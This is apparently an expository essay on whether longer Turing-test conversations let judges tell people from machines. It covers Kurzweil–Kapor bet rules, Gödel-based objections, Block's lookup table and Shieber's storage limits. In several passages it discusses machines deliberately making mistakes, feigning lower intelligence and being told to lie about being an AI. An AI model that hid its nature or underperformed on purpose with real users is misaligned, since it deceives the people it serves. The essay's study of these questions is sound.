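Turing noted that a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. He couldn't speed up, whereas a machine that is too good at something can slow down and make mistakes. Some people thought the judge could unmask a machine by setting it sums, since its "deadly accuracy" would betray it. Turing answered that the machine could make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

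The machine's mistakes have to be ones a person would make. The wrong sum in Turing's specimen dialogue, 105621 instead of 105721, is the answer someone would get by forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column into the hundreds. A machine that worked out 105721 correctly and then changed a digit at random might give 905721, which hardly anyone would produce by hand. Turing expected a fault in the machine to show up as a bad choice of mistake.

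A long test gives the judge much more evidence. With 500 sums, the judge can check whether the witness takes longer over bigger numbers, makes more mistakes when there is more carrying to do, and improves with practice. To pass, the machine needs a fairly good model of how people do arithmetic. But many people today would use the calculator on their phone and give a perfect answer in ten seconds, so a judge who treats accuracy as a sign of a machine may mistake the human for one.

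Turing also suggested that a machine might acquire human fallibility by being taught, because learning never makes a result a hundred per cent certain. Nobody would then have to design its mistakes one by one, which would help in a long conversation, where a judge would have time to spot a repeated trick. But a machine that learned differently from a child might also make different mistakes.

### Kurzweil's short cut

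Kurzweil's side of the 2002 bet was a practical version of the simulation argument. In the essay explaining why he expected to win, he argued that the computing power available for a given price was growing exponentially and would match the brain's well before 2029. Scientists were also scanning the brain in ever finer detail, and he expected them to understand its methods well enough to build them into software. The resulting machine would have general human abilities, rather than copy one individual, along with a computer's speed, memory and ability to share easily what it has learned.

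Kurzweil kept his prediction of 2029 in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He added that a machine good enough to pass would have to make itself look less intelligent than it was. This extends Turing's point about arithmetic to every subject.

So far, his predicted date has held up better than his predicted method. The programs that now pass tests of five or fifteen minutes learned mainly from text, and their builders did not work out how the brain holds a conversation. His argument also concerns a bet with a deadline. Growth in computing power makes a good imitator more likely to arrive soon, but it doesn't show whether a judge with no deadline would eventually catch it.

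### A question designed to defeat the machine

There seem to be mathematical questions that the machine cannot answer correctly however long it has, and asking one might serve the judge better than prolonging the conversation. Turing discussed this as the mathematical objection, which also challenges the second premise of the simulation argument.

It goes back to a theorem that Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed list of starting assumptions and fixed rules for deriving statements from them. Gödel's theorem covers any formal system that is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, and that can prove what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* calls a "moderate amount of number theory". For each such system, Gödel showed how to write a statement about numbers that amounts to "this statement is unprovable in this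 system". A consistent system cannot prove this statement, because it would then contradict itself, so the statement is true.

Turing proved a related theorem about computers, which is easier to turn into a question for a witness. Suppose the judge has a complete copy of the machine's program and designs a second device, called Contrary, that runs the copy and asks it, "Will Contrary ever answer yes?" If the copy replies "no", Contrary answers "yes". If the copy replies "yes", Contrary stays silent for ever. The judge then asks the witness the same question. If the witness is the machine, either answer will be wrong, because Contrary does the opposite of what its copy predicts. The machine can avoid a mistake only by never answering. In that case the copy never answers either, so Contrary stays silent and the correct answer is "no". A human who is sure that the machine never makes mistakes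 can follow this reasoning and answer "no".

Turing accepted the mathematical limits on machines but disputed what follows from them. He argued that people had only asserted, not proved, that the human intellect was free of such limits. He also thought people gave wrong answers too often themselves to have reason to be very pleased when a machine did. And anyone who caught a machine this way would have beaten only that machine, since another might answer correctly.

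Another weakness, which matters more for the test, is that the theorem applies only to a machine that must never be wrong. In a 1948 report that Copeland quotes, Turing wrote that the difficulty arises if one "is not willing to tolerate an occasional wrong result". A machine can give many wrong answers and still imitate a person. Asked about Contrary, it can guess, or say that it gave up maths at sixteen, and most human witnesses would do the same. If it guesses "no", then the right answer is "yes", and a human who also said "no" is just as wrong.

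The judge also needs the machine's program, which Turing's rules don't provide, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Even if the judge had the program, a question that included it would be very long. LLaMA-3-70B, the open model that judges questioned in one of the tests described earlier, contains about 70 billion numbers. A human witness who read one number a second without sleeping would need more than 2,000 years to read them all. The judge could refer to the program by name instead, but then the human would have to trust that the program never errs, which is certainly false for a language model.

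### What Lucas and Penrose answer

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argues that Turing missed the point, because the issue is whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. One thing that a mind can do and a machine cannot, however trivial, is enough to show a difference. Lucas treats the dispute as a game. His opponent, who believes that minds are machines, moves first by specifying a machine, and Lucas then finds the Gödel statement for that machine. The opponent may add the missing statement and try again, but this makes a new machine with a new Gödel statement, and so on without end. For Lucas, it doesn't matter that each triumph is over only one machine, because a model of a mind has to be some particular machine.

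Lucas accepts that engineers could build a machine to simulate any given piece of human behaviour, and denies only that a single machine could simulate every piece. He compares this to the fact that for any number there is a greater one, though no number is greater than all the others.

He also answers the objection that people are fallible. A formal system that contains a contradiction can prove anything, but people are not willing to say just anything. Our inconsistencies, he says, are "mistakes rather than set policies", and we try to correct them when we notice them. A machine that corrected itself in this way would still have a Gödel statement. This argument is reasonable for a machine that derives theorems, but much weaker against a program that converses, because such a program, like most people, can hold two conflicting beliefs without asserting everything that follows from them.

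In a 1990 lecture looking back on the dispute, Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, suggests questioning the person who claims that a machine models a mind, rather than the machine itself. The question is whether the machine would affirm its Gödel statement. If it would, it is inconsistent and not a model of a mind. If it wouldn't, there is something it cannot prove, so it must be consistent, and we can see that the statement is true. But a judge in a Turing test can question only the two witnesses, who may say whatever they like. So even if Lucas's argument succeeds against a theory of the mind, it doesn't give the judge a usable question. Lucas also admits that the argument fails against someone who holds that we are machines with a deep inconsistency that rarely surfaces, though he thinks this position ends in despair of reason.

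Penrose supposes that some system F contains every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use, and that a mathematician wonders, "Am I F?" If so, F must be sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The enlarged system F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", must then be sound too, so its Gödel statement is true and F′ cannot prove it. But the mathematician has just seen that this statement would be true if "I am F" were true, and F′ was supposed to capture insights of this kind. Penrose concludes that the mathematician is not F.

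The philosopher David Chalmers objected that nobody can consistently know their own reasoning to be sound. Penrose answered by restricting his argument to claims of the form "this computation never stops". He also specified that the "I" in the argument is an idealised mathematician, which makes it hard to apply to any witness a judge will meet.

Copeland points out a difficulty that Penrose admitted. The same reasoning works against "oracle machines", imaginary computers with an extra component that supplies answers no ordinary computer could calculate, and against more powerful oracle machines as well. Penrose called this result "rather alarming". *Orchestrated objective reduction* quotes the philosopher John Burgess as saying that most logicians think the Lucas–Penrose argument contains a fallacy but disagree about where. Gödel was more cautious and thought his theorems left open the possibility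 of a machine equal to human mathematical intuition, although nobody could prove that it was. Such a machine would be good enough for the imitation game, because its builders don't have to prove anything about it.

This kind of mathematics may also matter less because people die. Lucas reports an argument by the philosopher David Boyer that everything a person actually does in a lifetime is finite, so a machine could reproduce it afterwards. Lucas replied that it will be easy to outwit him when he is dead, but that a copy of a living person has to be ready for things the person has not yet done.

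A recording would not be enough, but a program could be. If the witness can read and type only some hundreds of millions of words, the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Some program could then handle all of them, even if it were just a gigantic store of prepared replies. Gödel's and Turing's theorems don't rule this out, because the questions on which a machine must fail include questions about the machine itself, and a full description of this program would be far too long for any human witness to read.

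## The case that the answer depends on the rules

Both of the previous arguments rely on rules that their supporters seldom spell out. French's judge does well because nobody forbids a survey beforehand and because everyone in the game shares one culture. The machine that keeps going forever does well because the human it has to match may go to bed, refuse to read a novel, and eventually give up. Under other rules, either argument could fail. Some writers therefore think nobody can say whether a conversation can tell a human from a machine until the rules are set.

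Rapaport (2026) argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* that there is no single Turing Test, only various similar tests, not all of which follow Turing's rules. He thinks it more useful to ask whether a machine consistently passes many such tests in front of many judges. He compares a verdict to the result of a television cooking contest, where a chef can lose because a judge hates blue cheese.

### What a verdict measures

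Jones and Bergen came to a related view from the results of their five-minute games. Judges chose GPT-4.5, which was told to play a shy young person who uses slang, as the human more often than they chose the real people it competed against. Since no machine can be more human than a human, the verdicts must measure something other than humanness. Jones and Bergen suggest that they measure how well a witness fits the judge's idea of people, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI, and a machine can beat a real person on both.

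The reasons judges gave support this. Some judged ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to be human because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." Verdicts based on a witness's ignorance were among the most accurate, since judges expect an AI to know things that many people don't.

The same machine, giving the same answers, could pass one year and fail the next because judges' expectations of machines change. Turing expected judges to try sums and chess problems, but few of Jones and Bergen's judges tested knowledge or reasoning, and most made small talk. A judge who has met only polite, wordy chatbots may mistake a curt one for a person until curt chatbots become common.

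This account fits ordinary judges. An ideal judge, by definition, has an accurate picture of people and machines, so only a real difference between human and machine replies matters. But the rules affect that difference too.

### Rules about the conversation

A cap on message length generally helps the machine, because the judge can't send long documents and the machine can't give itself away with a long, tidy essay. Short games also help the machine. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues argue in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025) that a five-minute limit puts the judge under time pressure. Five minutes also suits a machine posing as a shy person, since brief answers fit the persona. Over a week, a judge could reasonably expect even a shy person to open up.

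The machine needs permission to lie, since it has to deny being a machine. Jones and Bergen note that a language model with no instructions would fail by admitting it is an AI. Whether the human may lie matters more. A truthful human can draw on real memories, but one who invents a past could make the same slips as the machine. In the three-week example, the school cook might claim to be a retired diver and then get details about diving wrong. Jones and Bergen expect that the test would be harder for the judge if both witnesses had to deceive.

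Organisers also have to decide how quickly replies arrive. A machine that answers a paragraph in half a second is easy to identify, so Jones and Bergen delayed each reply according to its length and that of the judge's message. That helps the machine, but in a long test a careful judge might notice that the delays depend only on length, whereas people take longer over hard or embarrassing questions. It would be more neutral to deliver both witnesses' replies at fixed times, such as every hour. The judge would then learn nothing from the timing, but could ask only 16 questions in a 16-hour day.

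### Rules about the people

The choice of human witness can matter as much as the choice of machine. Jones and Bergen ran their five-minute games with psychology students at one university, who earned course credit, and with workers from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. The open model LLaMA-3.1-405B, playing the shy young person, won 45% of its games among the students and 65% among the Prolific workers. Students could ask each other about campus slang and lunch spots, which may explain part of the gap. But the students also judged better than the workers with nearly every kind of question, so it is unclear how much their shared background helped.

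Coaching and rewards matter as well. Jones and Bergen gave only the machine a character to play, and they suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who used slang. Witnesses are also easier to imitate if they earn the same credit for one-word answers as for trying hard, and this would matter more over several hours. Jones and Bergen used a two-party test in 2024 partly because it removes the effect of how humanlike the other witness is.

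The answer also depends on whether the rules allow software. A human witness who asks a chatbot to polish a reply will sound like a chatbot, which helps the machine. A judge who is allowed to run the replies through a program has an advantage, since programs can detect statistical differences that people miss, as the classifiers in the word association study did.

### Rules about counting

In a two-party test, the share of witnesses who are machines affects how much evidence the judge needs. Suppose a machine is four times as likely as a person to give a certain reply. If half the witnesses are machines, a witness who gives that reply has an 80% chance of being a machine. If only one in ten is, the chance is 31%, and the judge should still say "human". To be 80% sure that the witness is a machine, the judge would then need evidence nine times as strong, which would take a longer conversation.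 A machine can therefore pass more easily when machines are rare, provided the judge knows that they are.

Whether a machine passes can depend entirely on the pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which over 1.5 million players chatted with a hidden partner for two minutes. They recognised bots 60% of the time, so bots passed for human 40% of the time. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games and real people for human in 66%. The bots and GPT-4 would both pass at 30%, which some people read as Turing's pass mark. GPT-4 would narrowly fail at 50%, and would fall well short if it had to match real people.

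In the 2026 paper, Jones and Bergen treat a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, meaning that luck could plausibly explain the shortfall. The result therefore also depends on the number of games, and a smaller study is easier to pass. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of its 76 games among the Prolific workers, or 42%, which was not significantly below half. The same rate over 760 games would have been a clear failure. Jones and Bergen did not conclude that this version passes reliably, because it did much worse among the students.

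### Twenty-four hours of questions

Kapor and Kurzweil had to put their rules in writing because they had staked $20,000, payable to a charity of the winner's choice (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) sets out the procedure.

A committee of three runs the test, with one member for each side and one neutral member. It appoints three judges and three human witnesses, whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. In each trial, every judge interviews the computer and all three humans by text for two hours apiece, a total of eight hours per judge and 24 per trial. At the pace of Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, a judge could ask each witness nearly 90 questions in two hours, within the 50 to 100 that French recommended.

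All four witnesses may invent their histories. The judges and human witnesses must be people who have not enhanced their intelligence with a machine, whether an implant or an external computer. Read strictly, this rule bars judges from using software. By 2029 it may be hard to find people who never rely on AI, so the committee may have to decide how strictly to apply the rule.

After the interviews, each judge says whether each witness is human or a machine, and ranks the four from 1 for the least human to 4 for the most human. The computer passes only if it meets two requirements:

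- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- Its median rank (the middle one of the three ranks it gets) is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three humans.

Suppose the judges rank the computer 3, 2 and 3, so its median is 3. If the humans' medians are 4, 2 and 1, the computer meets the ranking requirement. This requirement stops a computer from passing just because generous judges call everybody human.

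The ranking requirement is also harsher than it looks. If a computer were so good that the judges could only guess, and they ranked the four witnesses in random order, it would meet the requirement in only about 56% of trials, even if every judge called it human. This is because it has to come roughly in the top half of four equally convincing witnesses. The rules require at least three trials but don't specify how many the computer has to pass, so the committee's choice could decide the bet. Out of three trials, this computer would pass all of them 18% of the time, at least two 59% of the time, and at least one 92% of the time.

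Kurzweil and Kapor can amend any rules that prove inconsistent, unfair, impractical or contrary to Turing's intent. But weaker tests don't count. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of its judges in five-minute conversations and was widely reported to have passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

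### Experts on both sides

*When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, asks about a test with quite different strengths. A "long" test lasts at least two consecutive hours. In an "informed" test, the judges and human witnesses all have expert knowledge of current AI systems and how they fail. In an "adversarial" test, the judges do their best to unmask the machine and the human witnesses do their best to show they are human. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses.

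The experts make this test harder than the bet, because a judge can try whatever currently trips up the machines, and a human witness who knows about the same weaknesses can answer in ways that a machine can't. But the pass mark is much easier. If all the judges agreed on the order of four witnesses and put the AI third, the AI would pass the Metaculus test, because it beat one of the three humans, but it would fail the bet. With three judges and five human witnesses, the perfect imitator would pass the Metaculus test about 93% of the time, because two or more judges are very unlikely to put it last.

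The Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019, was much less demanding than either. Early contests gave judges only a few minutes with each witness and confined the conversation to one topic that the contestant chose, such as "whimsical conversation". The topic limit ended in 1995, and the time judges had varied from year to year. The annual prize went to the most humanlike program even if it fooled nobody. Hugh Loebner also offered $25,000 for a program that judges couldn't distinguish from a person, but no program won it. The last contest had no human competitors, and visitors knew they were talking to bots.

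| | Loebner Prize, 2010 to 2018 | Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Metaculus test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 25 minutes for a human and a program together | 2 hours with each of four witnesses | At least 2 hours |
| Judges | Academics, journalists and others | Any three people the committee chooses | Experts on how AI fails |
| To succeed | Be the most humanlike program | Convince two of three judges and match the median rank of two of three humans | Seem more human than a fifth of the humans to half the judges |

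In October 2025, 175 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of 10 May 2029 for the long adversarial test. They gave it a 25% chance of happening by November 2026 and a 25% chance of happening after October 2033, which implies a 50% to 75% chance of it happening by the end of 2029. Forecasters on the same site were more confident about the bet. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked whether a computer would pass in time, and the 525 people who had answered by October 2025 gave it an 85% chance. One reason for the difference may be that the bet doesn't require expert judges. Another is that its rules provide for a final session in 2029, while nobody has to organise the long adversarial test.

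Forecasters disagree even when the rules are the same. Manifold's prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil a 60% chance in July 2025. Another Manifold market, *AGI When?*, concerns a high-quality adversarial test. In its comments, traders quoted its headline forecast as 2031 and suggested that the bet's committee might want more data than three judges' verdicts. The bet was still open in April 2026. Most of these forecasts are more than a year old, and language models have improved considerably since.

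### Would an unlimited test make the rules irrelevant?

One could reply that these details matter only in short, artificial tests. If nothing limited the conversation, a judge would eventually find any difference that existed, and if there were none, no rule could help the judge tell the human from the machine.

Unlimited length makes some of the rules matter less. Caps on length disappear by definition. If machines are rare, the judge needs stronger evidence to identify one, and a longer conversation can supply it as long as the replies keep providing evidence. The pass mark also matters less, because if the judge's accuracy approaches 100%, the machine will fail under any sensible mark.

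But other rules determine whether there is any difference to find. If the human witness may use software and copies out whatever a language model suggests, and the machine is that same model, both witnesses' words come from one source and even an ideal judge could never tell them apart. Few people would go that far, but every answer that the human polishes with a chatbot removes some of the evidence. The bet's rules prevent the opposite trick, hiding a person inside the machine, by barring biological humans and neurons from the computer. Letting the human invent a life story or releasing all replies on the hour also removes evidence that more conversation would not restore.

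Even with unlimited time, the answer also depends on who the judge is. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish two reasons a judge can fail: the text contains no clue to who wrote it, or the judge misses the clues. They showed pairs of answers, one by a person and one by GPT-5, to human judges and to GPT-5 itself, and GPT-5 was much better at telling which was which. A human judge who doesn't know what to look for could read for a month and still miss the clues.

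Finally, the organisers must decide when the judge may stop. Suppose a judge keeps a tally of suspicious replies and gives a verdict once one witness is ten ahead. If the two witnesses are exactly alike, chance alone will eventually produce that lead, so the judge will always reach a confident verdict and will be right half the time. Organisers could guard against this by making the judge repeat the test with new pairs of witnesses, but then they would have to choose how many pairs to use and how many mistakes to allow.

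## Whether a long test rules out stored answers

A person can read and type only so much in a lifetime, so a machine could in principle pass for human by storing a reply to everything a judge might ever say. One can calculate that less than a minute of talk is enough to rule out such a machine, provided that it only looks up replies and never works anything out.

### Aunt Bertha's tree

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described how to build a machine that uses stored answers in an hour-long test. The programmers list everything the judge could type first and write one sensible reply to each. Under each reply, they list everything the judge could type next and again write one reply to each, continuing until the list covers the full hour. Block thought the programmers would need a specific person in mind to make the replies convincing. He proposed his Aunt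 Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to a teletype to answer silly questions.

During the test, the machine finds the branch that matches the judge's message, prints the reply stored there, and waits at that point in the tree for the next message. It never analyses a sentence or adds two numbers. If the judge asks for 347 plus 702, the machine prints whatever the programmers decided Aunt Bertha would say. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, adds that the machine must also store a timing for each reply, because Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to do the addition.

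Asking the same question twice would not expose the machine, because each stored reply depends on what has already been said. If the judge asks a second time about Aunt Bertha's favourite soup, the programmers could have stored "Leek, as I said" as the reply. Two judges who compared notes would have a better chance, as McDermott points out, because the same table governs every conversation. If they had typed the same things, they would have received identical answers.

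Block concluded that the machine would pass despite having "the intelligence of a toaster", so being able to pass isn't enough to make something intelligent. The tree is just as much of a problem for a judge who only wants to know which witness is the machine. If people wrote the replies and did the job well, a judge who stays within the hour is reading human answers written in advance.

### After the hour

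If the programmers knew the time limit in advance, they could in principle build a table that passes, but no finite table passes at every length. A table built for an hour has no replies for the sixty-first minute. In a test with no time limit, the judge can expose any finite table by continuing for longer than the programmers planned.

Block replied to this objection that few people could pass a test lasting ninety years, and nobody could pass one lasting five hundred. The programmers could therefore store enough answers for a human lifespan. That is a fair answer, since the conversation can't outlast the human witness, but the table would have to be very large. Suppose the judge typed as much as the full-time typist described earlier, 350 million words over fifty years. At Shieber's figure of five binary digits of information per word, which the next part explains, the number of branches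 would have more than 500 million digits.

Block also imagined programmers who keep adding to the tree during the test, without seeing the judge's messages, and who reuse the tape from branches that the conversation has passed by. Such a machine would never have to run out of replies. Block was attacking a definition of intelligence, so the machine only had to be logically possible, and he didn't claim that anyone could build it.

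The machine also can't discuss news that breaks during a long test, because its replies were written before the test began. Block suggested giving it the personality of a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years, or updating the tree of replies from time to time. The castaway persona might work for an hour, but over three weeks a judge would expect even a castaway to start learning about recent events.

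### Counting the branches

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the judge's side of the conversation contained one bit, the tree would need two branches. Each further bit doubles that number, so ten bits would need 1,024 branches and twenty bits about a million. The machine's side adds no branches, since the programmers write only one reply for each branch.

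The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposed that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's test takes 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. If half of those sentences are the judge's, a tree would need 10^750 branches, which is also impractical.

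McDermott counted the messages a judge could type, including nonsense. A 500-character message using the 95 printable keyboard characters could be any of about 7 × 10^988 strings. When he limited the judge to the 10,000 most common words, plus a few invented words and punctuation marks, he still found about 10^367 possible messages. Storing a reply to each of them would take more space than the universe has, even if the judge sent only one message.

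### The longest conversation a table could cover

Shieber turned the calculation round and asked how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. The argument in the 2007 paper has five steps:

1. According to quantum theory, nothing can store a bit in a space smaller than about 10^-35 metres across. Using anything smaller would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. A cubic metre can therefore hold at most 10^105 bits.
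2. The machine can't make use of anything too far away for light to have reached it since the big bang. Shieber took a cube 15 billion light years on each side as a generous limit, which is less than 10^79 cubic metres.
3. Multiplying these gives 10^184 bits for the whole accessible universe. Shieber raised this to 10^200 to be safe.
4. The number of branches passes 10^200 when the judge's side of the conversation reaches about 670 bits.
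5. English carries about one bit per character, because a reader can guess most letters from what comes before. So 670 bits is about 670 characters, or 140 words.

Speaking 140 words takes less than a minute at 200 words a minute. Typing them at 40 words a minute takes a judge three and a half minutes, not counting the time spent reading replies.

Shieber called this the critical length. It hardly depends on the physics, because a store has to double in size to cover one more bit. Shieber also gives two stricter limits on the universe's storage, one from the holographic principle, which ties the information in a region to its surface area, and one from the physicist Seth Lloyd. Here are the lengths that different stores could cover, at one bit per character and 200 words a minute:

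| Store | Capacity in bits | Judge's words covered | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's estimate for the universe | 10^90 | 60 | 18 seconds |
| Holographic limit for the universe | 10^120 | 80 | 24 seconds |
| Shieber's generous limit | 10^200 | 133 | 40 seconds |
| The same, if wrong by a factor of 10^1000 | 10^1200 | 800 | 4 minutes |

In a follow-up, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber removed the need to know how big the universe is. A machine can't use a stored reply if the signal takes longer than the test to arrive, so most of a store many light years wide would be useless in a short conversation. This lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A more realistic store, a ball one mile in radius that holds a terabit (10^12 bits) in every cubic centimetre, could cover 5.6 seconds of speech, or about 19 words.

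Block had anticipated an argument from physics. He suggested that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so the whole table could fit inside a head. Shieber answered that the holographic limit applies however finely matter divides. But the two disagree less than they seem to, because Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, which is all Block needed to show that passing a test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. Shieber showed that no judge will ever meet such a machine, except in a very short conversation.

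### How a few questions can test all the rest

The judge can't tell what is behind the screen from the critical length alone. In any one conversation the judge asks only a few questions, and a modest table could hold the answers to them. The judge also needs a reason to think the witness could have answered other questions the judge might have asked.

Shieber found one in the idea of an interactive proof, which computer scientists introduced in 1985. Suppose Peter claims that two networks, each with thousands of dots joined by lines, are different and not just the same network drawn in two ways. Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, redraws it with the dots scrambled, and asks Peter which one it came from. If the networks differ and Peter is good enough at comparing them, he will always be right. If they are the same, the scrambled drawing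 matches both equally well and he can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million, so twenty correct answers give Victoria good grounds to believe him, though not a proof in the ordinary sense. The test works only because Peter can't predict her choices.

Like Victoria, the judge is testing a claim, here that the witness can reply sensibly to almost anything. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch. If 75 out of 100 darts land on red, the patch probably covers more than half of the board. Similarly, if a witness could reply sensibly to fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning, its chance of doing well on at least 75 out of 100 chosen at random would be less than 1 in 500. With 1,000 lines of questioning, the chance of reaching 75% falls to about 1 in 10^27. A judge can therefore learn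 about the whole tree from a sample of it. To handle half of the tree by lookup, a machine would have to store half of it, which is impossible beyond the critical length.

In practice, a single conversation would usually be enough to rule out stored answers. If the judge says twenty words more than a table can cover, the table has replies for at most one in 10^30 of the possible conversations.

All this assumes that the judge's questions are unpredictable, and real ones often aren't. Most of the judges in Jones and Bergen's games made small talk, and a table much smaller than the universe could store replies to the most common greetings and remarks about the weather. But a judge can easily choose unpredictable questions. There are 10^28 possible sequences of seven words from a list of 10,000. If the judge asks for a short story that uses seven such words in a given order, and each story takes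 at least 100 bits to store, Shieber's ball with a one-mile radius could hold fewer than one in fifty of the stories a machine might need.

A transcript is weaker evidence than a conversation, because someone who only reads the transcript can't know whether the person asking the questions agreed on them beforehand. Shieber gives the example of a demonstration in which the presenter keeps to subjects that the program handles well.

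### Tables with tricks

Block thought the machine could be imperfect, since people misread questions, get bored, ramble, and complain about the length of the test. He suggested a hybrid with a fairly small number of trees and some tricks like those of the chatbot ELIZA. He conceded that tricks only postpone the explosion in size, but thought they might postpone it for longer than it takes to imitate human conversation.

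McDermott responds that programmers who shrank the table enough would have written a program that works out its replies. Suppose the judge gives the name Pradeep and warns that the witness will have to recall it later. A pure table needs a separate set of branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name, while a program that can store the name and print it later needs only one set. McDermott argues that a few devices of this kind would barely reduce a tree with more than 10^18,000 branches, roughly the size his figures give for fifty exchanges. To reduce it enough, the programmers would have to handle grammar, meaning and the way conversations move between topics.

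Shieber's argument doesn't apply to programs that compute their replies, and the slot for a name is a small example of such computation. These programs don't need an entry for every conversation, so a limit on storage doesn't set a critical length for them. Block makes the same contrast with an imagined computer that simulates a person particle by particle. He writes that if it can do this for an hour, it may be able to do it for a year or a decade with the same equipment.

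McDermott also shows that a table and a computing program can behave identically for a while. Someone could build the table by giving a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind every possible first message and recording each reply, then doing the same with every possible second message, and so on until the hour is up. This produces Block's tree without a person writing any of the replies. McDermott concludes that if the original program had a mind, nobody can simply assume that the table lacks one. A judge would see a difference in the sixty-first minute, when the table has run out of replies and the program continues.

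### Programs that store a lot and also compute

Making a table of stored answers a hundred times larger lets it cover only between six and seven more bits of the judge's input, or about one more word. With the same increase in storage, a program that works out its replies and refers to a saved transcript can hold a conversation a hundred times longer. Fifty years of full-time typing by both the judge and the witness would take up about 4 gigabytes as plain text, which fits on a memory stick.

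Language models store a great deal of text in some form, and they also produce replies that nobody wrote. Shieber's calculation helps show how much of a conversation they could handle by storage alone. The 70 billion numbers in the open model LLaMA-3-70B take up roughly 10^12 bits at 16 bits each, a common format. A table of conversations that size would cover about 40 bits from the judge, or eight words. The model gives relevant replies to messages of several hundred words, so it can't be looking up whole conversations. People can't be doing so either, because even at 10^15 bits, the highest estimate of the brain's storage that Turing cited, a table would cover only ten words.

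Nobody has proved that every program capable of passing must, like a table of stored answers, grow exponentially with the length of the test. The claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that the human witness manages long conversations with a brain of fixed size. Anyone who defends it would have to hold that brains do something that no computer of reasonable size can imitate.

A language model may still answer some questions, especially famous ones, mostly from storage. The judge can check for this by changing one detail of a well-known riddle so that the usual answer is wrong. A witness who gives the usual answer anyway is probably reciting. But this is weak evidence that the witness is a machine, since a person who knows the riddle and reads too quickly may do the same.

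A program can also pass with almost no storage and no understanding of the conversation. Shieber wrote a six-line program that takes two tests at once and relays each judge's messages to the other. Every reply comes from a human, however long the tests last, though both judges may find it odd that their witness asks so many questions. A longer test wouldn't solve this problem, so the organisers would have to forbid the trick or cut the machine's outside connections.

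## Whether small differences add up as a conversation lengthens

A program that computes its replies never runs out of them, so a judge can catch it only if it writes differently from a person. If it is slightly more agreeable than most people, for example, one reply gives the judge almost no evidence, but a thousand may give a lot. How much depends on how the judge combines the evidence and how much people differ from one another.

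### Adding up the evidence

After each reply, an ideal judge multiplies the odds that the witness is the machine by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the machine would give that reply divided by the probability that a human would. Suppose the judge has an endless list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the witness would lend a neighbour a car. Half of all people answer yes to each one, while the machine answers yes 55% of the time. A yes then has a ratio of 0.55 ÷ 0.5, or 1.1, and a no has a ratio of 0.45 ÷ 0.5, or 0.9. If the judge starts with even odds, 100 answers, 55 of them yes, bring the odds that the witness is the machine to 1.65 to 1, a probability of 62%.

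Statisticians add the natural logarithms of the ratios because adding is easier than multiplying. Each yes adds 0.095 to the judge's running total, and each no subtracts 0.105. A total of zero means even odds, a positive total points to the machine, and a negative one to a human.

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a rule for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. The judge sets an upper and a lower limit beforehand and keeps asking questions until the total evidence crosses one of them. For a 5% chance of error each way, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94, which are plus and minus the natural logarithm of 19, because a 95% probability is the same as odds of 19 to 1. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, used Wald's test to study how much text a judge would need to tell a language model's writing from a person's. Liu (2024), in *Predicting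 AGI by the Turing Test*, describes the Turing test itself this way, though with a simplified judge who only reads and asks no questions.

This total never changes when the two witnesses are exactly alike, so it also avoids the false confidence a judge can get from just counting suspicious replies.

### How many replies the judge needs

The divergence, D, is the average amount by which one reply moves the total in the right direction. In the example, the machine's replies move it by 0.55 × 0.095 − 0.45 × 0.105, or about 0.005. (The average for a human's replies is slightly different in general, but nearly the same when the machine is a good imitator.)

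With a 5% error rate, the total reaches the correct limit 95% of the time and the wrong one 5% of the time, so on average it moves (0.95 − 0.05) × 2.94, or 2.65, toward the correct limit. Each reply moves it D on average, so the judge needs about 2.65/D replies. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the same formula to calculate how much text it takes to show which of two models predicts human writing better.

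| Machine answers yes (people: 50%) | D | Replies for 5% error | Replies for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.05 | 53 | 90 |
| 55% | 0.005 | 530 | 900 |
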